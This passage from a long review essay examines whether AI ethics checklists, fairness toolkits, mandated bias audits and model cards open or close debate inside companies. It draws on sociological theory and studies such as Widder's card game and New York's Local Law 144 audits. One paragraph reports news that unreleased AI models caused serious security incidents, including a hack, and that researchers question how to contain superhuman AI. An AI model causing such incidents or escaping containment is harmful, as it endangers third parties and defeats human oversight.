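On the manufacturing team, the "random crashes" card prompted a man to say that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told his teammates, although they worked on physical systems and often discussed safety.

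Players also learned which colleagues shared their worries. One said the game had shown her "who my allies are in this fight". Widder and colleagues consider this the game's most promising effect, because people who know they agree may later act together.

The researchers doubt that the game would change a product directly. An ethics adviser had seen people discuss imaginary harms openly in training sessions, then become defensive when the conversation turned to their own projects. The same team also commented that staff might resist the game if it became a "checklist activity" required before a launch. People seem to have spoken freely partly because nothing depended on what they said. The researchers did not follow the teams afterwards, so they don't know whether the new allies ever acted together.

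### The checklist or the company?

The study is weak evidence that checklists narrow debate, because the game may have seemed broader than ordinary discussions at work for other reasons. Most players had no manager present. They had no real product to defend and no deadline for each round, and the cards changed the subject at random. Players were also comparing a recent game with older conversations, which they may have remembered badly.

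A researcher could separate the effects of the product discussed, the manager's presence and the checklist by having teams discuss either their own product or an imaginary one, with or without their manager, and giving a checklist to half the teams in each condition. Widder and colleagues did not compare a group that used a checklist with one that didn't.

Widder's team draws its direct evidence about tools mainly from one participant at the streaming company, who found the company's internal tools "a lot more directed" than the game. The tools were built on the assumption that she wanted to build a model. They contained narrow questions, such as whether the model used protected demographic information, and less about its effects on society. The team treats this as discursive closure, but the participant was describing the questions, and the study doesn't report that she or anyone else dropped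 a concern because of them. An ethics adviser at the other company also found the game more creative than an ethical impact assessment, but she linked the difference to having all the details of a real system.

Most of the other influences would be just as strong without a checklist. For example, a new employee can be afraid of her boss at a company that has no ethics checklist. The streaming company may also have written narrow tools because its teams already had narrow jobs, as Bourdieu would expect.

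Sometimes a checklist goes beyond a company's practice and includes concerns that nobody there knows how to act on. The fairness checklist that Madaio and colleagues developed includes the advice to "consider aborting development" if a team can't reduce the harms it finds in a prototype. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations about adapting the checklist, although only three had already used it. One interviewee didn't know who had the authority to make the final decision to go ahead or stop. Another loved a question about who would gain or lose power from a system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

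A document can still cause an omission. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that had used a template to describe one dataset and adapted it for a second that it believed was similar. The template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset, so the team left them out. This is a clearer example of a tool narrowing what people covered than anything in the card-game study, although it concerns only what the team wrote down, and its members may have discussed the missing subjects.

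Widder and colleagues argue that disclaimers, such as the statement in Microsoft's fairness checklist that its items are meant to prompt discussion, won't stop checklists from closing off debate. They recommend changes such as adding randomness. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it on a checklist.

### Whose complaints count

Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, used 75 interviews to examine which ethical complaints people in technology treat as legitimate. He conducted the interviews between early 2021 and late 2023, mostly with men in technical roles. The work overlaps with the card-game study, and both include a participant's remark about how men "take up space" in discussions, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

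Many of the people he interviewed regarded ethics forms as a chore, and some tried to make ethics more respectable by presenting it as a kind of engineering. One engineer disliked his organisation's model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and performance, because two people might fill it in differently. His team was writing software to fill it in automatically. In a group discussion, participants kept citing books and studies to support their points.

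Widder thinks that the more ethics relies on numbers for its authority, the less room it leaves for people who speak from experience. He still calls it crucial that researchers measured how facial recognition performs for people of different genders and skin types. Those measurements reached the US Congress.

In his most detailed case, a woman of colour developing virtual reality software asked her team to let users change the skin colour of the hands they saw, and to make the product usable with one hand. She first made a scholarly and commercial argument, citing papers suggesting that diversity brings users back. When this didn't work, she explained that she saw white hands where her own should have been. She was told that nobody had asked for the change, and the hands ended up grey for everyone.

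Bourdieu's theory suggests that concerns survive only if credentialed people restate them in the terms of an official code. The developer was the only woman of colour on the team, and feared that colleagues would dismiss her view as a quirk of her identity. She restated her concern in terms that companies usually respect and still failed, so the right vocabulary isn't always enough. The change to grey hands resembles a retranslation, because it removed the white skin but dropped her reason for objecting to it.

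The case can't show that her standing decided the matter. The company might have given a senior white man the same answer, since the features would have taken work and no paying customer had asked for them.

Other interviews better fit Bourdieu's prediction about standing. The woman who deferred to an engineer with 20 years' service judged what he said partly by his position. Bourdieu also thought rank matters less in informal company, and one participant found it easier to speak from experience when she discussed AI ethics with only women and other feminine colleagues. But these are people's own accounts of why they spoke or kept quiet, and don't show whether a checklist made rank matter more.

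One of Widder's cases doesn't fit the comparison with law. In Bourdieu's account, lawyers gained control of labour disputes by mastering a code that everyone else needed. In Widder's case, a machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out her company's release procedure for one product. Her teammates then left it to her every time, so her expertise brought her more paperwork and no obvious authority. The difference is probably that losing a court case costs a company money, whereas most engineers see a release form as a chore.

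Personal experience did count on a team developing a body-scanning app, and nobody had to turn it into a statistic first. Team members tried the scanner on themselves and recognised that the results could make some people feel worse about their bodies. They added a tutorial warning users that they might be shocked. The developer who described this attributed the team's care partly to a "passion for the user, for the customer", so the concern also suited the business.

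### With a toolkit and without one

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing how practitioners work with and without a tool. It studied 30 machine learning practitioners and two code toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Twenty of the practitioners already knew one of the toolkits. The other ten first considered how to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, then took a tutorial on one toolkit and tried a similar task, predicting how much people would use medical services.

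Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed unfair results, compared fairness metrics and considered how to reduce unfairness. This supports Foucault's prediction that people will say more about the topics a tool covers.

Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits made people think either more or less about wider harms, such as those from using a model for an unsuitable purpose or the environmental damage from training it. Foucault's account also requires people to exclude what a tool omits, which the study does not support. But the newcomers always worked without the toolkit first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Some credited the interviewers' questions more than the software. Everyone also worked alone with an interviewer, so nobody could dismiss a colleague's concern.

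Experience made a large difference to how people used the toolkits. Six of the ten practitioners who were new to fairness took them at face value, for example by applying every available metric without asking whether it suited the task, compared with two of the 11 most experienced. Those who had discussed fairness with researchers or people from other disciplines were more likely to choose a metric for a reason. Among practitioners with more experience of fairness, 55 per cent expressed concerns about the toolkits, including that they might narrow people's thinking. That concern is an informed opinion, but Balayn and colleagues didn't observe the toolkits narrowing people's thinking about wider harms.

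The practitioners also described limits that came from business rather than software. Whoever had ordered a model usually decided whether to use it, regardless of what its developers had found. One man said in a job interview that a company should recommend music worth listening to, and the manager told him that this was idealistic and that the company was all about revenue.

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) studied how readily engineers notice ethical problems while preparing training data. Boyd reported in a related 2021 article that datasheets help them notice these problems. A datasheet consists largely of questions about a dataset, so it resembles a checklist more than a code toolkit does. But an engineer who notices a problem still has to decide whether to mention it to her team.

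### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how teams talk with and without an AI ethics checklist, but some recent research observes people at work. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on governance and project meetings at one organisation. They concluded that practitioners' resistance to responsible AI work mattered more than further improving templates and checklists. This fits the view that the organisation narrows debate more than the checklist does, although a study of one organisation can't show what would have happened without its templates.

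*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) shows that people can think narrowly without a checklist. In its experiment, participants named possible harms of healthcare AI, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. In the control group, which had no story to work from, 79 per cent of the answers were about damaged health, lost services or privacy. Other participants read a story about the technology, and some also discussed it.

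The researchers measured the variety of answers with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly across types. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each type. Entropy was 2.329 for the control group, 2.927 for those who only read a story and 3.701 for those who also discussed it. Raising 2 to each of these values gives the equivalent number of equally common types, about 5, 8 and 13. Cultural and political harms came up only in the discussion group. A researcher who gave a team a checklist and counted the harms the team missed would therefore need to know how many the team would have missed without the checklist.

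Some newer tools combine a checklist with conversation. The training described in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) uses a checklist to help people get started and encourages groups to debate its questions. *AI LEGO* (2025) includes a checklist meant to help people who aren't AI developers spot harmful design choices early. If such a tool broadens discussion, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the checklist or being in a group with other people.

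There also seems to be no such comparison for teams in which AI writes most of the code and documentation. Widder's interviews and those by Balayn and colleagues took place in 2023 or earlier. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) is about the related question of when AI can usefully help a team think of a system's benefits and risks.

The engineer who was automating his model cards had already wondered whether "you actually need a person to answer these questions". If software can complete a form, a team could satisfy every item without discussing any of them. A language model could also suggest harms that nobody on the team had thought of, and researchers have begun to build tools that do this. But somebody would still have to read the suggestions and be willing to bring them up.

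## How a checklist can help workers object

An engineer who says in a meeting that a product may treat some customers unfairly holds up colleagues who want to finish, and they may decide that she is the problem. If the team has to complete a form with a question about unfair treatment, she only has to read the question out. The case for checklists is that they can turn a personal objection into a routine part of the job. Junior staff have the most to gain, because offended colleagues can do them the most harm.

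A practitioner told Madaio and colleagues that there was no official checkpoint for raising fairness, so the only way to do it was by "being this annoying squeaky wheel", which this person already was about too many other things. Another had watched senior employees advise a room full of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, and thought this was "an easy thing to say for a senior level person".

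### Designing a fairness checklist

These remarks come from Madaio and colleagues' study of 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services and consulting projects. The researchers first interviewed 14 people about how their teams dealt with fairness. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some of their colleagues drafted a checklist with six to fourteen items for each of six stages, from first imagining a system to changing it after launch.

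The researchers then took the draft to 27 workshops with 38 people. Participants put sticky notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items their teams would find especially easy or hard. In a second round, the researchers also showed participants storyboards of a checklist working well or badly in an office and asked them to draw their own.

Most fairness work depended on chance and on a few committed people. An engineer might spot a problem and mention it to whoever sat nearby. Participants thought a checklist could make this work official, which matters when a team is short of time. As one put it, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". Several wanted an equivalent of the "big red button" in software security, which would let anyone stop a launch without becoming known for it.

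Participants also worried about box-ticking. One remembered colleagues who had completed a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their software was safe. Others expected teams to game any numerical target. The final checklist therefore has no pass mark. Teams are meant to "scrutinize" their plans and define their own fairness criteria, which gives them something to debate.

The study provides good evidence of what practitioners hoped for and feared, but little evidence of what a checklist does. It covered only fairness, and the researchers had not yet tried the finished checklist with working teams. They recruited through AI mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, which probably attracted people who already cared about the subject. The second round had 21 participants across 19 workshops, so nearly all of those workshops had a single participant, and the researchers could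 not observe whether colleagues would treat an objection with more respect because it was on a list.

The best evidence of an actual effect is one participant's memory of accessibility checks, which test whether disabled people can use a product. For a while, teams at the participant's company wouldn't delay a launch over accessibility problems, but later they "definitely" did. With a clear checklist, it didn't matter if only one person had asked for a review. On Bourdieu's account, whether an objection succeeds should depend heavily on who makes it. If one employee of any rank could get a review, the checklist had made rank matter less, at least for the problems it covered.

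But the company's leaders may have started to take accessibility more seriously for other reasons, such as disability law or customer complaints. Many participants thought a fairness checklist would work only if leaders made fairness a priority. One recalled a chief technology officer telling staff to think about ethics, "and that was magic"; the instruction worked because of the officer's rank.

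A larger study also suggests that leaders matter. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about generative AI. Some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely where leaders were committed or the organisation had principles for responsible AI. Product managers could review their own work or protect private data without much support, but they needed the organisation's backing to run an audit or delay a product. Engineers often see product managers as the people who decide what gets released, but the managers mostly thought they were upholding rules from above.

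The survey can't show that written principles caused the better practices, because a company that cares about ethics is likely to have both. It does suggest that a junior worker with a checklist may persuade her product manager and still not change anything.

### A license to critique

The 2017 article that traced closure to old promises, detailed design and routine also proposed that organisations remedy it by deliberately creating a license to critique. It argued that employees may not question a standard even when nobody has forbidden them to.

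Under this proposal, managers treat a standard as a set of suggestions and ask staff for alternatives. An employee can take an idea to whoever could act on it, without going through her boss. Staff don't have to agree on what sustainability means, but they need shared rules for discussing it. The company also holds meetings where people can raise taboo subjects without worrying about its public image. Somebody might ask why most of the effort goes into gender equality when everyone knows corruption is the bigger problem. The sustainability manager, who would normally check that people follow the standard, has the job of provoking such questions.

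Similarly, the person in charge of an AI company's fairness checklist could start each review by asking what the list has missed, and let the newest team member answer first.

But managers grant this freedom and can take it away. According to the article, employees should offer criticism constructively, and it should help the organisation improve. A dairy worker who suggests using less packaging clearly meets this standard. An engineer who wants her company to abandon its most profitable product may not, and the people who judge whether she does may have approved the product themselves. If she suspects that they will stop tolerating her criticism, she will probably choose her words carefully from the start.

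The article makes a fair case for some limits, since completely unstructured participation can lead to endless discussion and disappointment. But its proposal relies on managers to listen to their critics and not punish them, and includes no way to make managers do so. The article also presents the proposal without testing it. Customs about contradicting a superior differ between countries, and Deng and colleagues found that only nine of their 161 studies of responsible AI in industry included participants from Asia.

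Some companies protect criticism only when it concerns breaches of their own rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates AI developers' written plans for managing severe risks from their most capable models. It gives xAI 75 per cent for its "speak-up culture", partly because xAI promised to let employees report "concerns about noncompliance" anonymously and without retaliation.

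This promise helps an employee who thinks the company is breaking its framework, but it may not help one who thinks the company is following a bad framework. xAI also said that employees could warn government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". That covers dangers the framework omits, but an employee who doubts a product's purpose could rarely claim that the product poses an imminent threat.

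### Questions for vendors and officials

People outside a company don't need its managers' permission to criticise it, but may not know what to ask. Krafft, Young and colleagues designed the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for community advocates, and describe it in *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits* (2021). They worked with the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and two other civil rights groups, one Japanese American and one Muslim. Panels of activists, including campaigners for immigrants and for people who had been in prison, commented on the drafts.

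The toolkit grew out of a Seattle law. From 2017, the city had to publish a list of its surveillance technologies and a report on each one, and invite public comment before the city council considered approving it. Residents could therefore object officially, but many lacked the technical knowledge to do so effectively.

A flowchart helps people work out whether a technology is an automated decision system, and a worksheet helps them compare what its seller and the government say it is for. A questionnaire gives them questions to ask officials and vendors, such as who besides the manufacturer has tested a face recognition system, how well it works locally, and whether anyone will reuse its data for another purpose. A resident can notice that an official has no answer without understanding how the system works.

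Krafft and colleagues considered a checklist for their toolkit, with yes-or-no questions that would lead residents to rate a system as low, medium or high risk. They chose open questions instead so that community groups could reach their own conclusions, including that a city should reject a technology. The toolkit is therefore less likely to end an argument than a checklist with a pass mark.

Its designers still had to leave things out. The civil rights groups wanted tough questions that an official could answer, so the questionnaire gives less attention to whether making surveillance equally accurate for everyone conflicts with having less surveillance. The designers also cut back the questions about privacy and data security, because Seattle already had policies on both. That was sensible in Seattle, but the toolkit is freely available online. An advocate in a city with no privacy policy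 could work through every question without noticing the gap, although there is no evidence that this has happened. Foucault's account would lead us to expect such omissions even from critics of surveillance.

In June 2020, members of a civil rights coalition tried the toolkit in a one-hour video meeting. They applied it to face recognition, a contact-tracing app and software that assesses defendants before trial. Most found the questionnaire very useful for their campaigns. Some were surprised by how many technologies the flowchart led them to count as automated decision systems, so a checklist can apparently raise concerns as well as exclude them. But the designers were present, and the participants included experienced campaigners. The session also didn't show whether using the toolkit would lead officials to give better answers or a city to change its plans.

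### Debates about unreleased models

Some staff at AI companies are now discussing whether to build a system, not only how to build it. They would not be doing so if ethics guidance closed debate very strongly. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. They were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

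These debates are strong evidence against the idea that working in an AI company makes such questions unthinkable, but weaker evidence about checklists. Both companies have published frameworks for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, so release was already an official topic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had "been clear that we may slow down or hold back". Employees who say that a model is too dangerous are therefore raising a recognised concern, as supporters of checklists would expect a written document to help them do. The debates don't show whether staff can as easily raise matters that the frameworks leave out.

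Senior people had also made the subject respectable. OpenAI's chief executive had praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive had written about slowing the pace. Employees have less reason to fear being seen as troublemakers when the chief executive has the same worry. Even so, some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Staff may be free to discuss stopping and still have little influence over whether the company stops.

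Bourdieu would suggest another explanation, that a crisis had reopened a settled question. Plausible candidates for the crisis include the serious security incidents that unreleased models had caused, among them a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, and the models' recent abilities, which had shocked researchers. But Mills notes that researchers had long wondered how humans could contain an AI with superhuman abilities. The question may have become more urgent without ever having been settled, in which case it was never doxa. And staff who doubt that a model is safe may still accept their company's definition of safety.

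To support Bourdieu's argument, a researcher would need evidence that the incidents led employees to dispute that definition. It would help to know whether they had also begun to question other things, such as who the customers were or who should have a vote on training. A news story about safety might not mention these subjects even if staff discussed them every day.

### From listed concerns to unlisted ones

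A list is most likely to prompt discussion of its own items when the team reaches them while it can still change the product, the questions have no obvious correct answer, and someone present can act on what people say. One practitioner in the later study by Madaio and colleagues described a team that discussed an ethics checklist at the start of each project. When someone later asked why a model used data on race or gender, the team could refer back to reasons it had already discussed. The same practitioner warned that such a checklist was for people "engaging in good faith". A team that wants to finish quickly can answer an open question with one perfunctory sentence.

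Adapting a checklist can also start an argument about its contents. Madaio and colleagues found that teams' decisions about which items to keep, change or remove were often contentious. Having to make these decisions gives workers an official reason to say that something is missing. But some doubted they were free to make major changes, and most expected a product or project manager to take charge. They mainly described adding rules specific to their field, such as protections for medical records, which a company would have to follow anyway.

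A checklist may help somewhat even with concerns it never lists. A worker who gets a fair hearing about a listed item may be more willing to object next time, and may learn which colleagues agree with her. Widder and colleagues emphasise that a checklist helps *individual* advocates with the issues it names, whereas a group of allies could press for something no list mentions.

A checklist could also make it harder for workers to object. Once a company sets aside official time for ethics, a worker who raises an unlisted concern may look more unreasonable than before, because she has already had her chance to speak. Balayn and colleagues interviewed people alone, so they couldn't have observed this kind of pressure.

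When a worker's concern isn't on the checklist, the checklist probably helps most if the concern resembles a listed one. Suppose a company sells software that watches students through their webcams during exams, and uses a fairness checklist. An engineer notices that slow internet connections cause the software to report some students for cheating. Even if the checklist doesn't mention internet connections, she can say that the fault is unfair to poorer students. A colleague who thinks nobody should film students in their bedrooms at all will find the checklist much less helpful.

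The checklist by Madaio and colleagues gives a worker who objects to student-monitoring software a chance to say so, because teams using it are supposed to consider a system's purpose and its role in society. But its advice to consider abandoning or shutting down a system applies when a team can't fix the harms or meet its fairness criteria. If the software monitored every student equally closely and made equally few mistakes about each group, the team might never reach that advice.

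## Adopting a checklist without changing the work

The team that makes the exam-monitoring software might also miss the advice about abandoning a system if somebody fills in the whole checklist in ten minutes on the afternoon before launch. In that case, the checklist probably hasn't helped anyone object, but it hasn't stopped anyone either. Sociologists call this ceremonial adoption, or decoupling: an organization adopts a standard in name while its daily work stays the same. If this is common, much of the disagreement about whether checklists open or close debate is about documents that hardly anyone uses.

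### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why an organisation's official procedures often have so little to do with what its staff do. They argued that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures work. A company without safety rules looks negligent, so it writes some and puts up signs. A company may also pay for economic analyses that perhaps nobody will "read, understand, or believe". The analyses still reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can show that they were prudent.

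Such procedures are written for every organisation, so they often suit a particular situation badly and may be slow and expensive to follow, but an organisation that openly refused would lose outsiders' support. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually respond by keeping the procedure separate from the work. Managers leave the work to professionals, avoid collecting figures that would show whether the procedure achieves anything, and keep the official goals vague. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," Meyer and Rowan wrote. Inspections become a formality, and outside bodies often accept this because trust is easier for them too.

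Meyer and Rowan didn't regard this as fraud. In their account, people assume their colleagues are acting in good faith and often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Their article proposes a theory and ways to test it, but doesn't report a test.

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, applied similar ideas to discrimination at work. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned such discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written policies, which showed attention to the law while leaving managers considerable freedom. She and her colleagues later examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated having such structures as a sign that an employer hadn't discriminated.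 Employers had therefore helped to decide what counted as obeying the law. Some of their policies may have worked, but judges who checked only whether a policy existed couldn't tell which ones did.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they often check its system for controlling the work rather than the work itself. A hospital auditor might confirm that there is a complaints procedure and that somebody signed the forms, without learning whether patients are better off. Power thought that staff sometimes kept the audit separate from their real work and sometimes changed their work to suit it. He therefore gives less reason than Meyer and Rowan to expect the work to stay the same.

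### What each account predicts

Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide which claims to investigate for fraud, and an actuary keeps asking whether the company should tell its customers. The insurer then adopts an ethics checklist that doesn't mention telling customers.

If the checklist closes debate, the actuary stops asking her question, or her colleagues start to reply that it isn't part of the review. If the company has adopted the checklist ceremonially, she asks as often as before and her colleagues still take little notice, while somebody else fills in the form. On Edelman's account, the important change comes later and outside the team, when a customer complains and a regulator or judge accepts the completed form as proof that the company was careful. Power's account suggests that an auditor will check the signature and the date, and that the team will get better at completing forms.

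A researcher would therefore have to look at the team's meetings, the product and how outsiders treat the form. Looking only at the product could mislead her, because the model might stay the same whether the checklist silenced the actuary or everybody ignored it. She would also need a fairly large study, since a small one could easily miss a change in what people say.

More than one account can be true of the same company. A form might have no effect on the team for a year and then persuade a judge. But ceremonial adoption conflicts with closure by routinization, because a routine can narrow what people discuss only if they take some notice of it.

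### Ethics staff without authority

The best evidence of decoupling inside AI companies comes from people hired to work on ethics. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people, but many refused to be interviewed, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars, but didn't observe product meetings.

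The ethics staff said that engineers were mostly friendly and said they were happy to help. But senior managers rarely gave the ethics staff the authority to require changes, or a formal role early in a product's development. Teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before launch. One woman recalled teams telling her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

Ethics staff therefore relied on persuasion. One retranslated her own concerns by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offering to help teams make a better product. Persuasion depends on knowing people, but companies kept reorganising their teams, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

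Ali and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decoupling. A company may have a policy that nobody carries out, or it may carry out a policy that has little to do with its intended result. In the second case, for example, an engineer might carefully test a model for fairness when it is too late to retrain it. A researcher who only checked whether companies used their checklists would miss this kind of decoupling.

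The interviews don't show that ethics work was purely ceremonial. Staff reported good experiences when they joined a project early, and whether a team acted on their advice depended on the people involved. Some of the tools also changed what people said. When one man recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, they asked him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" They seem to have wanted a number at which they could stop, which is closer to closing off debate than to ignoring the toolkits.

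In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) argue that a company's ethics office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power within the company. A symbolic office advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't promote them. To have power, an office must cope with uncertainties that affect other departments, be hard to replace, and be so central that closing it would quickly disrupt the company's main work.

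Their chief example of an office without power is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later, after criticism of its membership. Its unpaid outside members would have met four times a year and given advice that Google's engineers were free to ignore. The council illustrates well how little formal power an ethics body can have, but it is weaker evidence of what such bodies do, because it never had time to do anything.

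An office could also pass the test without ever changing a product. Suppose a company's customers refuse to buy software without an ethics certificate, and only the ethics office knows how to prepare one. The office would be hard to replace, and closing it would stop sales immediately. Meyer and Rowan would say that such an office matters because of its ceremonial value. Biddle and colleagues recognise that a powerful office can still take part in "ethics washing", but they don't discuss this kind of case. Some of their practical questions are more useful than the definition, especially whether the office can refuse to approve a project and has ever done so.

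### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which took effect in July 2023, let researchers see what employers do when an ethical check is compulsory. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor examine each tool every year for racial and sex bias. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule for each group, but the law doesn't require any particular result, so under it an employer could publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

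In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The figures can't show how many employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool's score replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own decisions. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit doesn't prove that anyone has broken the law.

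Employers also had a reason not to publish. The fine could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a company's lawyers may advise that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing evidence of bias. Employers may therefore have published mainly the favourable audits. In the audits the students found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8.

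*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports worse-looking results from a later and larger collection. Of the 116 audits the researchers could find up to early November 2024, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because one audit can contain many ratios.

Most of the audits were also incomplete, with 83 per cent lacking the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. Another 40 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 40 are women, the ratio falls to 0.64 if the tool rejected them all and rises to 1.21 if it picked them all. In general, if a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool picked *s*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*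 / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

A few audits had almost no connection to hiring. At least one used applicant scores from a random number generator. Yet some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this firm had failed anyone.

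These examples support the first half of Edelman's account, in which organisations offer a procedure as evidence that they have obeyed the law. They don't show the second half, in which a judge or regulator accepts that evidence. Employers who kept their audits private apparently feared that a court would use the numbers against them. An audit containing numbers is riskier for a company than simply having a policy, so Edelman's account may fit a checklist with no measurements better than it fits these audits.

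The city was poorly placed to notice when an employer hadn't done the work. In December 2025, the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article by DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city's own department had found one. A summary republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit.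 Power's point applies here because an inspector who starts from the paperwork learns least about companies that haven't produced any.

Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect the department to be more aggressive under its new commissioner.

Even without enforcement, the law changed some employers' work. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped using the tools. One company told Wright's team that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. These employers chose not to use a system, the option that critics say ethics guidance leaves out. They probably wanted to avoid trouble and had not been persuaded by anyone's argument, but their work still changed more than we would expect if adoption were only ceremonial.

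### Thousands of model cards

Documentation that no law requires is often incomplete too. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, where people share AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, which a reader would need most to object to a model.

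This pattern fits ceremonial adoption, because a developer can publish a model card without disclosing much that is awkward. But many people who share models there are students or hobbyists, who have no investors to reassure and may have run out of time. An empty section also doesn't show that nobody discussed the subject. Readers may pay some attention to the cards, since downloads tended to rise moderately when the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none.

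### How an unread form can end a discussion

A completed checklist can silence people even if it changes nothing about the work. Meyer and Rowan wrote that adopting an accepted procedure "protects the organization from having its conduct questioned". They also explained that questions become awkward because inspecting somebody's work suggests that they may be careless or dishonest. If a colleague has signed a form confirming that the team tested its model on older customers, an engineer who asks to see the results may seem to be accusing that colleague.

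An interview by Ali and colleagues comes close to this. They asked a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva, whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He bristled and said there had been no need, because "each team has its own standards and procedures, launches are reviewed". He added that the company was well managed, so ethical problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

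Siva was answering a researcher, so the interview doesn't show that he ever used these reviews to silence a colleague. He also didn't mention an ethics checklist. But a junior engineer who got the same answer could easily let the matter drop.

On Foucault's account, the concerns a checklist leaves out should be neglected most. But if people cite the completed form to dismiss concerns, they can dismiss a listed one just as easily, and perhaps more easily, because they can point to its box. The timing should also differ, with people objecting freely until someone submits the form and less afterwards.

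A carelessly completed form can also help a worker. If it records a test that she knows the team didn't run, she can report a specific falsehood, which may be easier than arguing that the product is wrong. Whether she reports it will depend on how the last person who made such a report was treated.

To find out whether completed forms end discussions, a researcher could record meetings and count how often people answered a concern by mentioning the form. She would also have to read the form, because a colleague who says "we looked at that in March" may be telling the truth. An experiment would give clearer evidence. She could give similar teams the same product and have somebody raise the same concern from the checklist in each. A third of the teams would have no completed form, a third would have one that dealt with the concern properly, and a third would have one with a tick and no explanation.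 If teams dropped the concern only when the form dealt with it properly, the answer would have persuaded them. If they dropped it just as often after seeing a bare tick, the form would have ended the discussion without anyone having thought about the problem.

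## Who writes the categories

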